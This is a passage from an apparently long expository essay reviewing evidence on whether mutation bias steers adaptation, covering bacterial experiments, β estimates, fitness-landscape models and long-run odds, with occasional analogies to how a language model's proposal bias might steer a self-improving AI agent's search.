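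*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) describes how beneficial mutations become rarer as a population of organisms adapts, especially in the class that its mutation bias favours. Once the population has used up the beneficial mutations in that class, it may have to rely on those outside it, in which case the bias only delays them.

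Choosing a dozen settings for a fixed program is close to the finite case, so testing enough candidates should reveal the best combination. An agent that writes its own tools may be closer to the open-ended case, because one tool can make others useful. If its language model often proposes new tools but seldom a different kind of memory, testing more candidates could simply speed up toolmaking. Whether this happens depends on how soon the returns from new tools decline.

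### How restrictive are the conditions?

The evolutionary biologists Erik Svensson and David Berger argued in 2019 that mutation bias could influence adaptation only under rather special conditions, and Svensson repeated the argument in 2022. Their reasons were that most natural populations already carry plenty of variation, selection in nature is often strong, and mutation rates are low. Svensson also objected that models of mutation bias typically involve one or two genes, whereas a trait such as body size depends on many genes with small effects. He accepted that mutation bias might matter in some populations of asexual microbes, but thought its supporters had exaggerated its importance.

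Cano, Couce and colleagues reply in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival* that Svensson imposed six requirements that the theory doesn't have: small populations, random drift, weak selection, high mutation rates, a strict origin-fixation regime, and a particular kind of interaction between mutations.

They trace the supposed need for small populations and drift to a different model, in which slightly harmful variants spread by chance. That can happen only when the population is small enough for chance to outweigh selection. Arrival bias concerns beneficial variants, which selection helps to spread in populations of any size. The reply is right that this bias doesn't depend on drift. Chance does eliminate many beneficial variants while they are rare, but if every copy survived, the frequent variant would still tend to arrive first. Population size matters because it affects how many variants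 compete, but a population can be quite large and still show the bias. Schenk and colleagues' smaller populations had about two million bacteria each, and they adopted the frequent deletions and duplications more often than the larger populations did.

The requirement for weak selection also fails. Stoltzfus's simulations gave the same ratio of wins across a 200-fold range of selection strengths, and the beneficial mutations in Schenk and colleagues' experiment had very large effects. It is the difference in benefit between the variants that counts. (An AI loop with a noisy test is another matter, since its selection can be too weak to distinguish the candidates at all.)

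The theory comes closer to needing low mutation rates than high ones, at least when the possible improvements are limited, because raising every mutation rate puts more variants in competition and usually weakens the bias's effect. The idea that the theory requires high rates goes back to Fisher and Haldane's argument about harmful variants.

Svensson has a stronger case about the origin-fixation regime. The reply points out that Yampolsky and Stoltzfus found effects well outside it, but the later gene simulations show β declining as the mutation supply rises. The bias can therefore have an effect outside the regime, but its effect is strongest within it, and a large enough supply can remove that effect almost entirely when the set of options is finite.

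The last disputed requirement is reciprocal sign epistasis, which here means that two mutations are each beneficial alone, but a carrier of either is worse off if it gains the other. Cano and colleagues answer that a model of a single adaptive step needs no assumption about how mutations combine, and that the effect also appears in simulations where the mutations' benefits simply add up. So the bias can influence which improvement comes first without this epistasis. Svensson's point still partly holds for lasting differences. If two improvements are compatible and no others compete with them, a population that adopts the one that arises more often can add the better one later. For the bias to have a lasting effect, something has to prevent that or keep supplying more improvements of the frequent kind.

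Svensson's best point is probably standing variation, which isn't among the six requirements that the reply rejects. When Stoltzfus and Yampolsky started their simulation with both variants present, mutation bias had no effect. But they started with equal numbers of each, and real standing variation can itself reflect mutation bias. Suppose two variants each used to reduce offspring by 1%, and a change in the environment makes both beneficial. Before the change, a variant that arises at a rate of one in 100,000 would have a frequency of about 0.1%, while one that arises a hundred times less often would have a frequency of about 0.001%. A population of 10,000 would then have about ten carriers of the frequent variant and usually none of the rare one. A population of ten million would have about 10,000 and 100, enough for selection to favour the rare variant if it were clearly better. Standing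 variation therefore cancels the bias only if the rare variant is already in the population. An AI system's archive of past designs has the same limitation, because the same proposer produced them.

The objection about traits affected by many genes also partly holds. Cano and colleagues cite models of longer-term evolution with many mutations, so the theory isn't restricted to two genes. But they acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to how mutation bias affects the average value of such traits, and that in the models where selection holds a single trait near an optimum, the bias shifts the trait only slightly.

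Svensson accepts that two populations in identical environments can diverge, and even become separate species, because different beneficial mutations happen to arise in them first. The reply's most effective argument is that if this order can matter when it is random, it can also matter when some mutations predictably tend to arise first. Svensson can still say that such cases are uncommon, and both sides agree that only evidence from real populations can settle that question.

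Both sides also accept that mutation bias can influence which improvement a population adopts under these conditions:

- More than one improvement is possible.
- The population has to wait for new mutations, because it doesn't already carry the variants it needs.
- Few beneficial variants compete at the same time.
- The difference in mutation rates is large enough, compared with the difference in benefit, to affect the odds.

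## Do real populations adapt in the direction their mutations favour?

The clearest evidence of arrival bias in real populations comes from bacteria, because researchers can change which mutations arise while keeping selection the same.

### Two mutators and one antibiotic

A mutator is a strain that lacks part of the machinery that prevents or repairs copying errors. Each defect raises the rate of particular kinds of mutation, so two mutators can have very different mutation biases. In *Bypass of genetic constraints during mutator evolution to antibiotic resistance*, Couce, Rodríguez-Rojas and Blázquez (2015) evolved 576 populations of *E. coli* from two mutators and an ordinary strain, repeatedly doubling the concentration of the antibiotic cefotaxime.

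All the bacteria carried TEM-1, an enzyme that breaks down cefotaxime well only after it acquires certain mutations. Few mutational routes lead to that improvement, and one of the two mutators had no raised rate for any of the known first steps. It should have fallen behind if improving TEM-1 had been the only way to become resistant, but both mutators evolved more than a thousandfold resistance. Both began with general defences against many drugs and then took different routes. The mutator with the apparently worse bias reached high resistance through mutations in PBP3, the protein that cefotaxime targets.

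So the bias affected how the bacteria became resistant but had little effect on how resistant they became. This looks more like steering than the experiment with value statements for coding agents did, because the two groups of bacteria ended up about equally resistant. But the difference might not have lasted, since the two mutators might have acquired each other's mutations if the experiment had continued.

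### Moving a hotspot

A mutator changes mutation rates throughout the genome, but Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution*, changed the rate at a single position. They used two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could no longer swim because they lacked the master switch for building flagella, the tails they swim with. On soft agar, a colony that can't move uses up the food around it. A mutant that regains the ability to swim spreads outwards in a visible ring, and the researchers sampled the ring's edge within a day of it appearing.

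In strain AR2, all 24 populations regained swimming through a mutation in the gene *ntrB*. In 23 of them, the mutation was the same single-letter change, from A to C at position 289. The other strain, Pf0-2x, makes an NtrB protein that is about 96% identical, but none of its 22 populations used that mutation.

Six of the differences between the two versions of the gene are close to position 289 and are silent, meaning they change the DNA but not the protein. The researchers swapped these six letters between the strains. None of the eight AR2 populations with Pf0-2x's letters used the common mutation, while eight of the ten Pf0-2x populations with AR2's letters did. These groups are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain AR2's fall from 23 in 24 to none in eight.

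The swap would be less informative if the silent changes had also made the mutation less useful. To check, Horton and colleagues built the mutation directly into the altered AR2 strain, and these bacteria swam about as well as those that had evolved the mutation in the original strain.

They also tested whether the common mutation won because it was the best. They put three *ntrB* mutants on the same plate in equal numbers and checked which was at the leading edge a day later. The common mutant won 4 of 15 contests, one with a short deletion won 8, and one with a different A-to-C change won 3, a spread that chance could easily produce. Appearing first mattered a great deal, and the common mutation usually appeared first. When the common mutant started three or six hours after the others, it won none of 16 contests.

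Researchers don't fully understand why position 289 mutates so readily. Horton and colleagues suspect that nearby stretches of DNA pair with each other and fold into a hairpin, which leaves some letters exposed to damage. Shepherd, Horton and Taylor (2022) found in *A Near-Deterministic Mutational Hotspot in Pseudomonas fluorescens* that the gene's location in the genome and the DNA strand it lies on also contribute.

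The hotspot also speeds up adaptation. In a later experiment, reported in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, Pf0-2x took three to thirteen days to regain swimming on a sparse growth medium, while the version with the hotspot took two to six. In some environments, however, the hotspot leads to a worse result. A language model's learned prior may involve the same trade-off, since it helps the model find working changes quickly but favours some of them for reasons other than quality.

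Because the researchers sampled each population so soon, the hotspot experiments show which mutation came first but not whether it would persist. The populations were still evolving, as some of the mutants acquired a second mutation during a 48-hour swimming test.

### Measuring the influence in three species

A single hotspot could be an exception, so Cano and colleagues looked for the effect across whole mutation spectra. They estimated β, which measures mutation's influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (proportional), using published lists of amino-acid changes that had apparently helped three species to adapt. Baker's yeast had adapted to salt, scarce sugar, a rich growth medium or the loss of a gene. *E. coli* had adapted to temperature stress in 115 separate populations. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, had become resistant to antibiotics in patients.

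They counted how many of these changes fell into each of the 354 possible kinds of codon-to-amino-acid change. They took the mutation rates from separate data so that the rates would not already reflect selection. The rates for yeast and *E. coli* came from experiments that let mutations accumulate under little selection, and those for tuberculosis came from silent differences between natural strains. The researchers then fitted the formula for β with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than simple chance would predict.

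| Species | Adaptive events | Distinct mutations | β (± standard error) | 95% interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713 | 534 | 1.05 ± 0.08 | 0.89 to 1.21 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 492 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 0.71 to 1.25 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 4,413 | 283 | 0.85 ± 0.23 | 0.31 to 1.37 |

All three intervals include 1 and exclude 0. The tuberculosis estimate is much less certain than the other two, despite the large number of events. In tuberculosis, the fastest class of mutation is 14.7 times as frequent as the slowest. With β at 0.85, the fastest class would be about ten times as common as the slowest among adaptive changes, other things being equal. With β at 0.31, the bottom of the interval, it would be only 2.3 times as common.

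To test whether the measured mutation rates mattered, Cano and colleagues replaced them with random ones a million times for each species. The random rates explained the adaptive changes better than the measured ones in only 0.2% of trials for yeast, 3.7% for *E. coli* and 4.2% for tuberculosis. They also estimated each species' mutation rates from its adaptive changes alone. These estimates closely matched the measured rates, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96.

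The β values near 1 are slightly surprising for yeast and *E. coli*, because beneficial mutations probably competed in those experiments, and competition should reduce β when the options are limited. The interval for *E. coli* extends down to 0.71, so a modest reduction there could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why prediction still varied

Although β was similar in the three species, the fitted model predicted the frequencies of the 354 kinds of change much better in some than in others. The correlation between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.68 in yeast, 0.41 in *E. coli* and 0.16 in tuberculosis. When the researchers grouped the same changes into the six classes of single-letter mutation, the order reversed, and the correlation with mutation rates was 0.93 in tuberculosis, 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.83 in yeast.

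The reason is that antibiotics leave the tuberculosis bacterium few ways to adapt. Rifampicin, for example, attacks one part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and only a handful of mutations there give resistance. The tuberculosis data contain 111 of the 354 kinds of change, compared with 176 for *E. coli* and 265 for yeast. A single mutation in the gene *katG* that protects against the drug isoniazid accounts for 445 of the 4,413 events. It is a transversion, although this species' mutations strongly favour transitions. Presumably it is common because it is so useful to the bacterium, which a model based on mutation rates can't take into account.

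Missing kinds of change explain only part of the difference. Cano and colleagues simulated data with β set to exactly 1, using only the kinds of change observed in each species. The average correlations were 0.76 for yeast, 0.75 for *E. coli* and 0.61 for tuberculosis, all higher than the real ones. Adaptive changes in tuberculosis are also spread very unevenly over the kinds that do occur, and in the simulations this unevenness made predictions worse too.

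The six classes also miss some differences in mutation rate. The common mutation in AR2 and one of its rivals in the plate contests were both changes from A to C in the same gene. A model based only on class would give them equal rates, even though the first arose far more often.

### Comparing fourteen species

Selection could also explain these results. Some biologists argue that transitions are common among adaptive changes because transversions tend to do more harm to proteins. Within one species, this explanation is hard to distinguish from mutation bias because both predict an excess of transitions.

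Comparing species with different mutation biases helps test whether transitions are common among adaptive changes only because they are better for proteins. If so, their excess shouldn't depend on how often a species' DNA produces them. Gitschlag and colleagues assembled 5,488 adaptive amino-acid changes from fourteen species, mostly microbes in laboratory experiments, and paired them with separately measured mutation spectra. The ratio of transitions to transversions among new mutations varied about tenfold between species.

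Species whose mutations included more transitions also had more transitions among their adaptive changes. β was estimated at 0.82 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.24). At 0.82, a tenfold difference in the mutation ratio corresponds to a 6.6-fold difference in the adaptive ratio, and at 0.44 it corresponds to a 2.8-fold difference.

When the researchers pooled all six classes of mutation, β was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.83). That figure mixes differences between classes with differences between species, so they fitted another model that gave each class its own baseline, which removes any advantage a class has in every species. β was again 0.71, with a wider interval of 0.53 to 0.91. Because of the baselines, a general preference of selection for transitions can't explain this result.

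The 5,488 events were spread unevenly across species. The median species had only 37, so the seven species with the most events supplied at least 95% of the total. The regression counts each species equally, so many of its points are noisy. To check that no single species was responsible for the result, Gitschlag and colleagues repeated the analysis fourteen times, leaving out a different species each time. The estimates that used all six classes stayed positive each time, but when they analysed the classes separately, one estimate became slightly negative without *E. coli*.

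### Mutations that came along for the ride

In organisms that reproduce asexually, a useless mutation can spread because it is in the same genome as a beneficial one. Selection hasn't chosen these hitchhikers for their own effects, so they should occur in roughly the proportions in which mutations arise. Counting them as adaptations would push β towards 1, which could produce a false result.

Cano and colleagues estimated that hitchhikers made up about 24% of the yeast changes and 13% of the *E. coli* ones. They then assumed the worst case, in which hitchhikers follow the mutation spectrum exactly, and removed changes in those proportions. The effect of mutation rates remained clear even after they removed 40% of the changes. To make it lose statistical significance, they would have had to remove about 65% for yeast and 44% for *E. coli*, roughly three times the estimated shares of hitchhikers.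 The tuberculosis data hardly have this problem, because experiments have confirmed that the mutations give resistance.

Gitschlag and colleagues used stricter inclusion rules, generally requiring evidence that a mutation had helped cause the adaptation, such as a follow-up experiment or a location in the drug's target. They checked these rules using silent mutations, which are unlikely to be beneficial. In the *E. coli* temperature data, 282 amino-acid changes passed, and only four silent mutations would have passed too. From this they calculated that about 3.6% of the amino-acid changes were hitchhikers.

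Their pooled estimates also remained significant after they removed 40% of the changes in the worst-case way. Two of the six classes were less robust on their own. One lost significance above 10% contamination and the other above 20%. Hitchhiking is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could matter for particular classes.

### Could likelier mutations also be better?

A more difficult possibility is that the mutations that arise most often are also the most beneficial. Selection would then favour the same changes as mutation, and a researcher might mistake the effect of selection for an effect of mutation.

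The size of β is some evidence against the idea that frequent mutations are also more beneficial. When beneficial mutations spread one at a time, how often a mutation contributes to adaptation depends on its rate multiplied by its benefit. If frequent mutations were also more beneficial, adaptive changes would therefore increase more than in proportion to mutation rates, and β would be above 1. Most estimates are at or below 1. This argument is weaker where many mutations compete, because differences in benefit could then account for more of β.

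Direct measurements are better evidence. According to Gitschlag and colleagues, in the few cases where researchers have measured the benefits of particular adaptive mutations, those benefits don't correspond to the mutation rates and can't alone explain the adaptive changes. In the plate contests with *Pseudomonas*, which are also a direct measurement, the most frequent mutation had no detectable advantage.

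However, measuring only the mutations that spread can be misleading. Gitschlag, Cano and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation and Selection Induce Correlations between Selection Coefficients and Mutation Rates*, distinguish the beneficial mutations that are possible, those that arise, and those that spread. The mutations that arise over-represent those with high mutation rates, and the mutations that spread also over-represent the most beneficial ones. Similarly, if someone picks children at random and asks about their families, the families will be larger than average, because large families have more children to pick.

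This double filter can create a correlation between a mutation's rate and its benefit. In one simulation, the researchers drew sets of ten beneficial mutations, choosing each mutation's rate and benefit independently. In 74% of the sets, the correlation was more negative among the mutations that spread than among all ten. Few mutations have a very high rate and few have a very large benefit, so a set of ten seldom contains one with both. Most of the mutations that spread then do so because of one or the other. Occasionally a set does contain a mutation with both, and it spreads so often that the correlation becomes strongly positive.

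A fair test therefore needs the rates and benefits of all possible mutations, whether or not they spread. The 2023 paper uses an unusually complete set of measurements for dengue virus growing in human cells. Of 32,166 possible single-letter changes, 237 were beneficial with reasonable certainty. Changes from C to T arose 22 times as often as the next most frequent kind. Only three of the 237 beneficial mutations were C-to-T changes, but those three were expected to account for about 40% of all occurrences of beneficial mutations.

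The average selection coefficient was 1.14 across the 237 possible mutations and 0.73 across those expected to arise, about a third lower. In this virus, the mutation bias tends to supply less beneficial variants, which is the opposite of what the objection requires. But this is one virus in one environment, and few species have comparable measurements.

### Birds and other wild cases

The populations in Cano and colleagues' study started with little genetic variation, and their members exchanged few or no genes. These conditions favour arrival bias, and Svensson mainly doubts whether they are common in nature. Cano and colleagues leave open whether mutation bias matters as much in sexual populations, where beneficial mutations from different individuals can combine.

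High-altitude birds provide a test outside those conditions. Their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has repeatedly evolved to bind oxygen more tightly. *The role of mutation bias in adaptive molecular evolution* (Storz, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) used these repeated changes to study the influence of mutation. Cano and colleagues report that the changes in bird haemoglobin tend to occur at CpG sites, where a C is followed by a G in the DNA. In vertebrates, the C at such a site often carries a chemical tag that makes it unusually likely to mutate.

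Stoltzfus and McCandlish collected a wider range of natural examples in which separate lineages had adapted through the same mutations. According to the biology blog Sandwalk (2019), they found 231 events along 55 mutational paths in ten groups of cases. These included changes that tune light-sensitive proteins in the eye to different colours or protect animals from heart poisons. Without a mutation bias, one transition would be expected for every two transversions, but transitions were more common than that.

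These cases suggest that the effect isn't confined to laboratory microbes, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments. Nobody can rerun the evolution of mountain birds with a different mutation rate at CpG sites. Biologists also usually don't know which other mutations would have helped the birds, or whether the useful variants were already present when the birds' ancestors moved uphill. If they were, frequent mutations could still have been over-represented among them, as with standing variation generally.

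### One letter at a time

Almost all of this evidence concerns single-letter DNA changes that alter one amino acid, often under intense selection from an antibiotic or another severe stress. Under such selection, one mutation can make a large difference, so researchers can identify it and count how often it recurs. Traits such as body size depend on many genes, so there is no single mutation to count. Gitschlag and colleagues say that their results do not bear directly on such traits. Studying complex forms such as limbs and wings requires other kinds of evidence, including comparisons of fly wings over long periods.

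We can also learn little from the data about sequences of steps. Cano and colleagues' *E. coli* data contain 602 changes in 115 populations, or about five per population, so they include later steps as well as first ones. But the analysis pools the changes regardless of order, so β would look much the same whether mutation rates had influenced all steps equally or had influenced the early steps strongly and the later ones hardly at all.

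A decline over time is quite plausible, because adaptation tends to use up the beneficial mutations in the favoured class first. Gitschlag and colleagues acknowledge that later steps of adaptation might favour the rarer kinds of mutation, which would reverse the relationship they measured. The same depletion could explain why Sane and colleagues' *E. coli* strains gained access to more beneficial mutations when their mutation bias was reversed.

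## Does the effect of a bias last over many steps?

When a bias affects which improvement comes first, the effect lasts only if later steps don't undo it. In the earlier example, three out of four populations adopt variant A before variant B. If the two variants work well together, all the populations can end up with both. But if each variant makes the other harmful, populations keep the one they adopted first, and the 3-to-1 split is permanent.

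### One peak or many

Biologists picture the possible designs as a fitness landscape, in which a design's height is its fitness. An adaptive walk is a series of single changes that each take a population uphill. It ends at a local peak, a design that no single change improves, even if much better designs exist elsewhere. As with the climbing robot, a bias can affect which peak a population reaches if the landscape is rugged, meaning that it has many peaks. If the landscape is smooth, with only one peak, the bias can affect only the route the population takes.

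In *Mutation-Biased Adaptation in a Protein NK Model*, Stoltzfus (2006) simulated proteins evolving on artificial fitness landscapes to see whether a bias would persist over many steps. In an NK model, a sequence has *N* positions, and each position's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other positions. The computer draws these contributions at random. When *K* is zero, each position has a best state regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. Raising *K* creates more peaks, because a change that improves one position's contribution can reduce the contributions of others.

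The simulated mutations favoured either the DNA letters G and C or the letters A and T. Some amino acids, such as glycine and proline, have codons rich in G and C, while others, such as lysine and phenylalanine, have codons rich in A and T. This bias could therefore change which amino acids the proteins contained. The walks typically took around a hundred steps, and every step was an improvement. Even so, a modest bias, of a size found in real species, changed the proteins' composition "substantially and persistently". Stoltzfus and Yampolsky considered whether some resistance to such a trend might build up, but in these walks it was never enough to remove the trend.

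The bias steered the walks, at least within the model. The walks ended on peaks, so running them for longer under the same rules would not have closed the gap. But a random landscape has good designs spread throughout it, which makes steering easy. If all the good proteins had been rich in lysine, selection would have forced every walk towards them.

Over a long walk, too, a bias predicts the overall mix better than it predicts any particular result. Suppose a walk involves ten choices, each with 3-to-1 odds in favour of the direction that mutation favours, and no later step reverses a choice. On average, 7.5 of the ten choices go that way, but all ten do in only about 6% of walks. A self-improving agent whose language model favours human-like changes could similarly end up mostly human-like without matching any particular human design.

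### Measured landscapes

Cano and Payne (2020), in *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution*, used landscapes built from existing laboratory measurements instead of random ones. The measurements covered 746 transcription factors from 129 species. These proteins switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA. The data gave each protein's binding strength for all 32,896 eight-letter DNA sequences, counting matching sequences on the two strands as one. Cano and Payne treated binding strength as height and simulated populations climbing towards stronger binding.

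When mutations spread one at a time, mutation bias changed the chance of reaching the highest peak. In landscapes where the uphill paths consisted mostly of transversions, that chance was 12% with a strong bias towards transitions and 31% with a strong bias towards transversions. Even in landscapes without this skew, varying the bias changed the chance by a factor of 1.7. The same bias can therefore help a population reach the highest peak or leave it stuck on a lower one, depending on which mutations make up the uphill paths.

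When many mutations competed, the bias no longer affected the chance of reaching the highest peak. Populations with different biases still settled on somewhat different mixtures of sequences, with a median overlap of 91%, compared with 98% for repeat runs with the same bias. This agrees with the earlier finding that a large mutation supply weakens the effect of a bias when there are few options. An eight-letter sequence has only 24 single-letter changes, so a large population can try them all. A program has far more possible edits than any loop could test, so generating many candidates is less likely to help a coding agent escape a poor peak.

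The binding data also show that a bias doesn't always make evolution more predictable. Every landscape had some mutation bias that concentrated the populations on fewer routes to the highest peak, but 93% also had one that spread them over more routes. Cano and Payne's figures depend on the simplifying assumptions that stronger binding is always better and that fitness rises in proportion to it. In real organisms, a gene sometimes needs weak binding.

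### The long-run odds

In an adaptive walk, every step increases fitness. Real populations sometimes lose fitness because a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance, and this lets them leave a fitness peak. If they can move in both directions for long enough, the proportion of time they spend on each design no longer depends on where they started.

Imagine a huge number of separate populations of size *N*, each of which has either design A or design B. Write *u*(A→B) for the mutation rate from A to B, and φ(A→B) for the probability that a single new copy of B spreads through a population that has A. In the long run, the number of populations switching from A to B must equal the number switching back:

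P(A) × *Nu*(A→B) × φ(A→B) = P(B) × *Nu*(B→A) × φ(B→A)

Rearranging this gives the long-run odds:

P(B) / P(A) = [*u*(A→B) / *u*(B→A)] × [φ(A→B) / φ(B→A)]

The first ratio is the mutation bias. For the second, let *S* be 2*N* times the fitness advantage of B over A. The standard formula makes φ(A→B) proportional to *S*/(1 − e^−*S*). The reverse change has the same formula with −*S* in place of *S*, and dividing one by the other leaves e^*S*. Therefore:

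P(B) / P(A) = mutation-bias odds × e^*S*

*The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) pointed out that this formula has the same form as the equation physicists use for how often a system occupies states of different energy. High fitness corresponds to low energy, and a large population to a low temperature. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) showed that essentially the same formula holds for a wide range of population models. With more than two designs, the first factor becomes the ratio of the times populations would spend on each design without selection.

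Suppose that mutation alone would make A 1,000 times as common as B, but B is fitter. The odds change with *S* as follows:

| *S* | e^*S* | Long-run odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | even |
| 13.8 | 1 million | 1 to 1,000 |

In a population of 1,000, *S* reaches 6.9 when B is only 0.35% fitter. In a population of a million, 0.00035% is enough. Making the bias ten times stronger raises the *S* needed to offset it by only 2.3. So over a long enough time, selection easily outweighs even a strong bias, provided that the difference in fitness between the two designs affects which one is selected.

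If selection favours none of the variants over the others, *S* is zero and the bias remains at full strength however long the process runs. This could be true of many features of a program. A benchmark that checks only whether a program gives the right answer quickly will give two equally fast, correct programs the same score, even if only one has a layout that any programmer would recognise. The bias could then keep the program's layout familiar indefinitely without limiting its score, so the program could still come to perform far better than anything people have written.

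The number of designs of each kind also matters, as *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution* (2015) shows for short stretches of DNA. Suppose a protein binds best to one ten-letter sequence, and thirty other sequences differ from it by one letter. If a single mismatch reduces *S* by 3, the best sequence is about twenty times as likely as any one of the thirty, but the thirty together are 1.5 times as likely as the best. Similarly, if there are many good human-like designs and only one slightly better unusual one, a process that can move to worse designs as well as better ones may spend most of its time on the human-like ones.

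A bias can also affect how good the long-run result is. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* (Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues, 2010) modelled proteins under selection to fold stably and found that the best mutation bias depended on population size. Small populations did best with a bias toward A and T, intermediate ones with a bias toward G and C, and large ones with almost no bias.

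### Why the long run may never come

The long-run formula holds only if a population can become less fit as well as more fit. Sella and Hirsh found that once the balance is reached, harmful changes spread as often as beneficial ones. A self-improvement loop that rejects every change that lowers the score stays at the first design it reaches that no available change can improve. Its early biases can therefore permanently affect the result, even when a much better design exists. A loop that branches from an archive of past agents can still move to a lower score by going back to an older agent and changing it in a different way.

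Even when the formula applies, it doesn't give the time needed to reach the balance. Suppose B is 0.35% fitter than A in a population of 1,000, and mutation turns A into B once in 100 million births. A copy of B that will spread then appears about once every 14 million generations.

If A and B are on separate peaks, the wait can be much longer. Suppose B is 1% fitter than A, but the only route to it passes through a design that is 1% less fit than A, with the same mutation rate for each step. At one generation an hour, the less fit design would spread by chance about once in 280 billion years. B could arise sooner if one of the few carriers of the first change gained the second before their line died out. That would still take more than 500 million years, so no experiment could distinguish the delay from steering.

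### Using up the favoured improvements

On a smooth landscape, a steady bias tends to weaken its own effect, because the improvements it favours run out first.

Tuffaha, Varakunan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifts in Mutation Bias Promote Mutators by Altering the Distribution of Fitness*, worked this out for two classes of mutation. Let *M* be the number of possible mutations, *a* the fraction of them in the first class, and *f* the fraction that are beneficial at the start, which is the same in both classes. Let *b* be the fraction of mutations that actually arise in the first class. After the population has adopted *n* beneficial mutations, about *bn* of them come from the first class and (1 − *b*)*n* from the second. The fractions that are still beneficial are:

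first class: *f* − (*b*/*a*) × (*n*/*M*)

second class: *f* − [(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)] × (*n*/*M*)

If *b* is greater than *a*, the bias favours the first class, and the first class loses its beneficial mutations faster.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible transitions and 200 possible transversions, and a tenth of each would be beneficial. Mutation produces transitions 70% of the time. The first ten beneficial mutations the population adopts will be about seven transitions and three transversions. That leaves 3 of the 100 transitions beneficial (3%) and 17 of the 200 transversions (8.5%). Because 70% of new mutations are still transitions, 2.1% of new mutations are beneficial transitions and 2.55% are beneficial transversions. The next mutation adopted is now more likely to be a transversion, although the mutation bias hasn't changed.

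A population with a different bias would do better at this point. With the old bias, 4.65% of new mutations are beneficial. If transitions fell from 70% to 10% of mutations, the figure would be 7.95%. (The formulas are only reliable early on, because they assume that adoptions continue in the original proportions. After fifteen adoptions, they would have used up more beneficial transitions than there were.)

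Tuffaha and colleagues also simulated populations of about 5,000 on NK landscapes, without assuming that mutations spread one at a time. After 100,000 generations in which 70% of mutations were transitions, a transversion was about twice as likely as a transition to be beneficial, and the average beneficial transversion was about 1.5 times as beneficial as the average beneficial transition. The same pattern appeared on smooth and rugged landscapes, and the differences were smaller when the original bias was weaker.

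Reversing the bias gave a modest advantage by itself, but a much larger one when combined with a higher mutation rate. In one set of runs on a smooth landscape, the researchers changed the mutation rate, the bias, or both in 5% of a population that was already fairly well adapted, and recorded how often the descendants of that 5% took over. Raising the mutation rate a hundredfold made this less likely than chance, because it produced too many harmful mutations. Completely reversing the bias roughly doubled the chance, and making both changes increased it eightfold.

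### Evidence from *E. coli*

If ordinary *E. coli* has favoured transitions for long enough, it should have used up more of its beneficial transitions than of its beneficial transversions. A strain that mostly produces transversions should then gain more beneficial mutations. Sane, Diwan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shifts in mutation spectra enhance access to beneficial mutations* by deleting a DNA-repair gene, which made most new mutations transversions.

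The researchers collected 80 descendants of the ordinary strain and 79 of the altered one, each carrying a single new mutation, and measured how fast they grew in sixteen environments. On average, 36% of the altered strain's mutations were beneficial, compared with 28% of the ordinary strain's. To test whether the missing repair gene made the same mutations more beneficial, the researchers put 19 mutations into both strains. Each mutation had similar effects in the two strains in all but one environment, so the difference came mainly from which mutations arose.

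In the accompanying simulations, reducing or reversing an established bias always increased the average share of beneficial mutations, with greater gains for larger shifts and for populations that had been adapting for longer. Introducing a bias into an unbiased population made no difference on average, so having a bias is not an advantage in itself. Depletion also occurred on rugged landscapes, even though populations there followed many different routes to different peaks. A bias can therefore steer a population to a particular peak and also use up the improvements it favours on the way.

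If changing the bias is useful, it might have changed back and forth as bacteria evolved. The researchers reconstructed gains and losses of repair genes across 1,093 bacterial genomes. In more than 80% of lineages, successive gains and losses would have pushed the bias in opposite directions, which is more than they expected by chance. But the reconstruction can't show whether selection caused this or, if so, whether it acted on the bias or on the overall mutation rate.

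The 2025 experiment by Sane and colleagues covered a much wider range of biases, and reversing the bias again gave access to more beneficial mutations. It used 694 single mutations in seven strains, whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. The theory also predicts a benefit from reversing the bias between mutations towards A and T and those towards G and C, but Sane and colleagues found none.

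Given that failure, transversions may simply be better for *E. coli* in these conditions, regardless of which mutations it used up in the past. Both experiments measured which improvements were left after a history that nobody observed. A more convincing test would start with identical bacteria, let groups of them adapt for a long time with opposite biases, and then check whether each group had run short of the improvements its own bias favoured.

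Agashe, who led the research, told NCBS, the Indian research centre where she works, that she expected the principle to apply to the "sampling of ideas" as well. If it applies to a self-improving agent, the kinds of improvement its language model proposes most often would become scarce, and kinds it rarely proposes would make up more of what the agent adopts. Switching to a language model with a different bias would then help most after progress had slowed. None of this applies if the favoured kind of improvement never runs out, as in the open-ended model of Gomez, Bertram and Masel.

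### How the most variable traits evolve

For traits such as body size or wing shape, biologists measure how much heritable variation a population has in each trait and combination of traits. If tall animals also tend to be heavy, for example, the population varies most along a line from short and light to tall and heavy. When selection is equally strong in all directions, a population changes fastest in the direction it varies most.

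Suppose that wing length has nine times as much heritable variation as wing width, that the two vary independently, and that selection pulls both towards a fixed optimum, more weakly as they approach it. When length has covered 90% of the distance, width has covered only about 23%. Width keeps changing after length has nearly stopped, and eventually both reach the optimum, but an observer who saw only the earlier point would conclude that variation was directing evolution. If variation only delays evolution in this way, related species should differ mainly in the most variable direction at first, and this tendency should fade over time.

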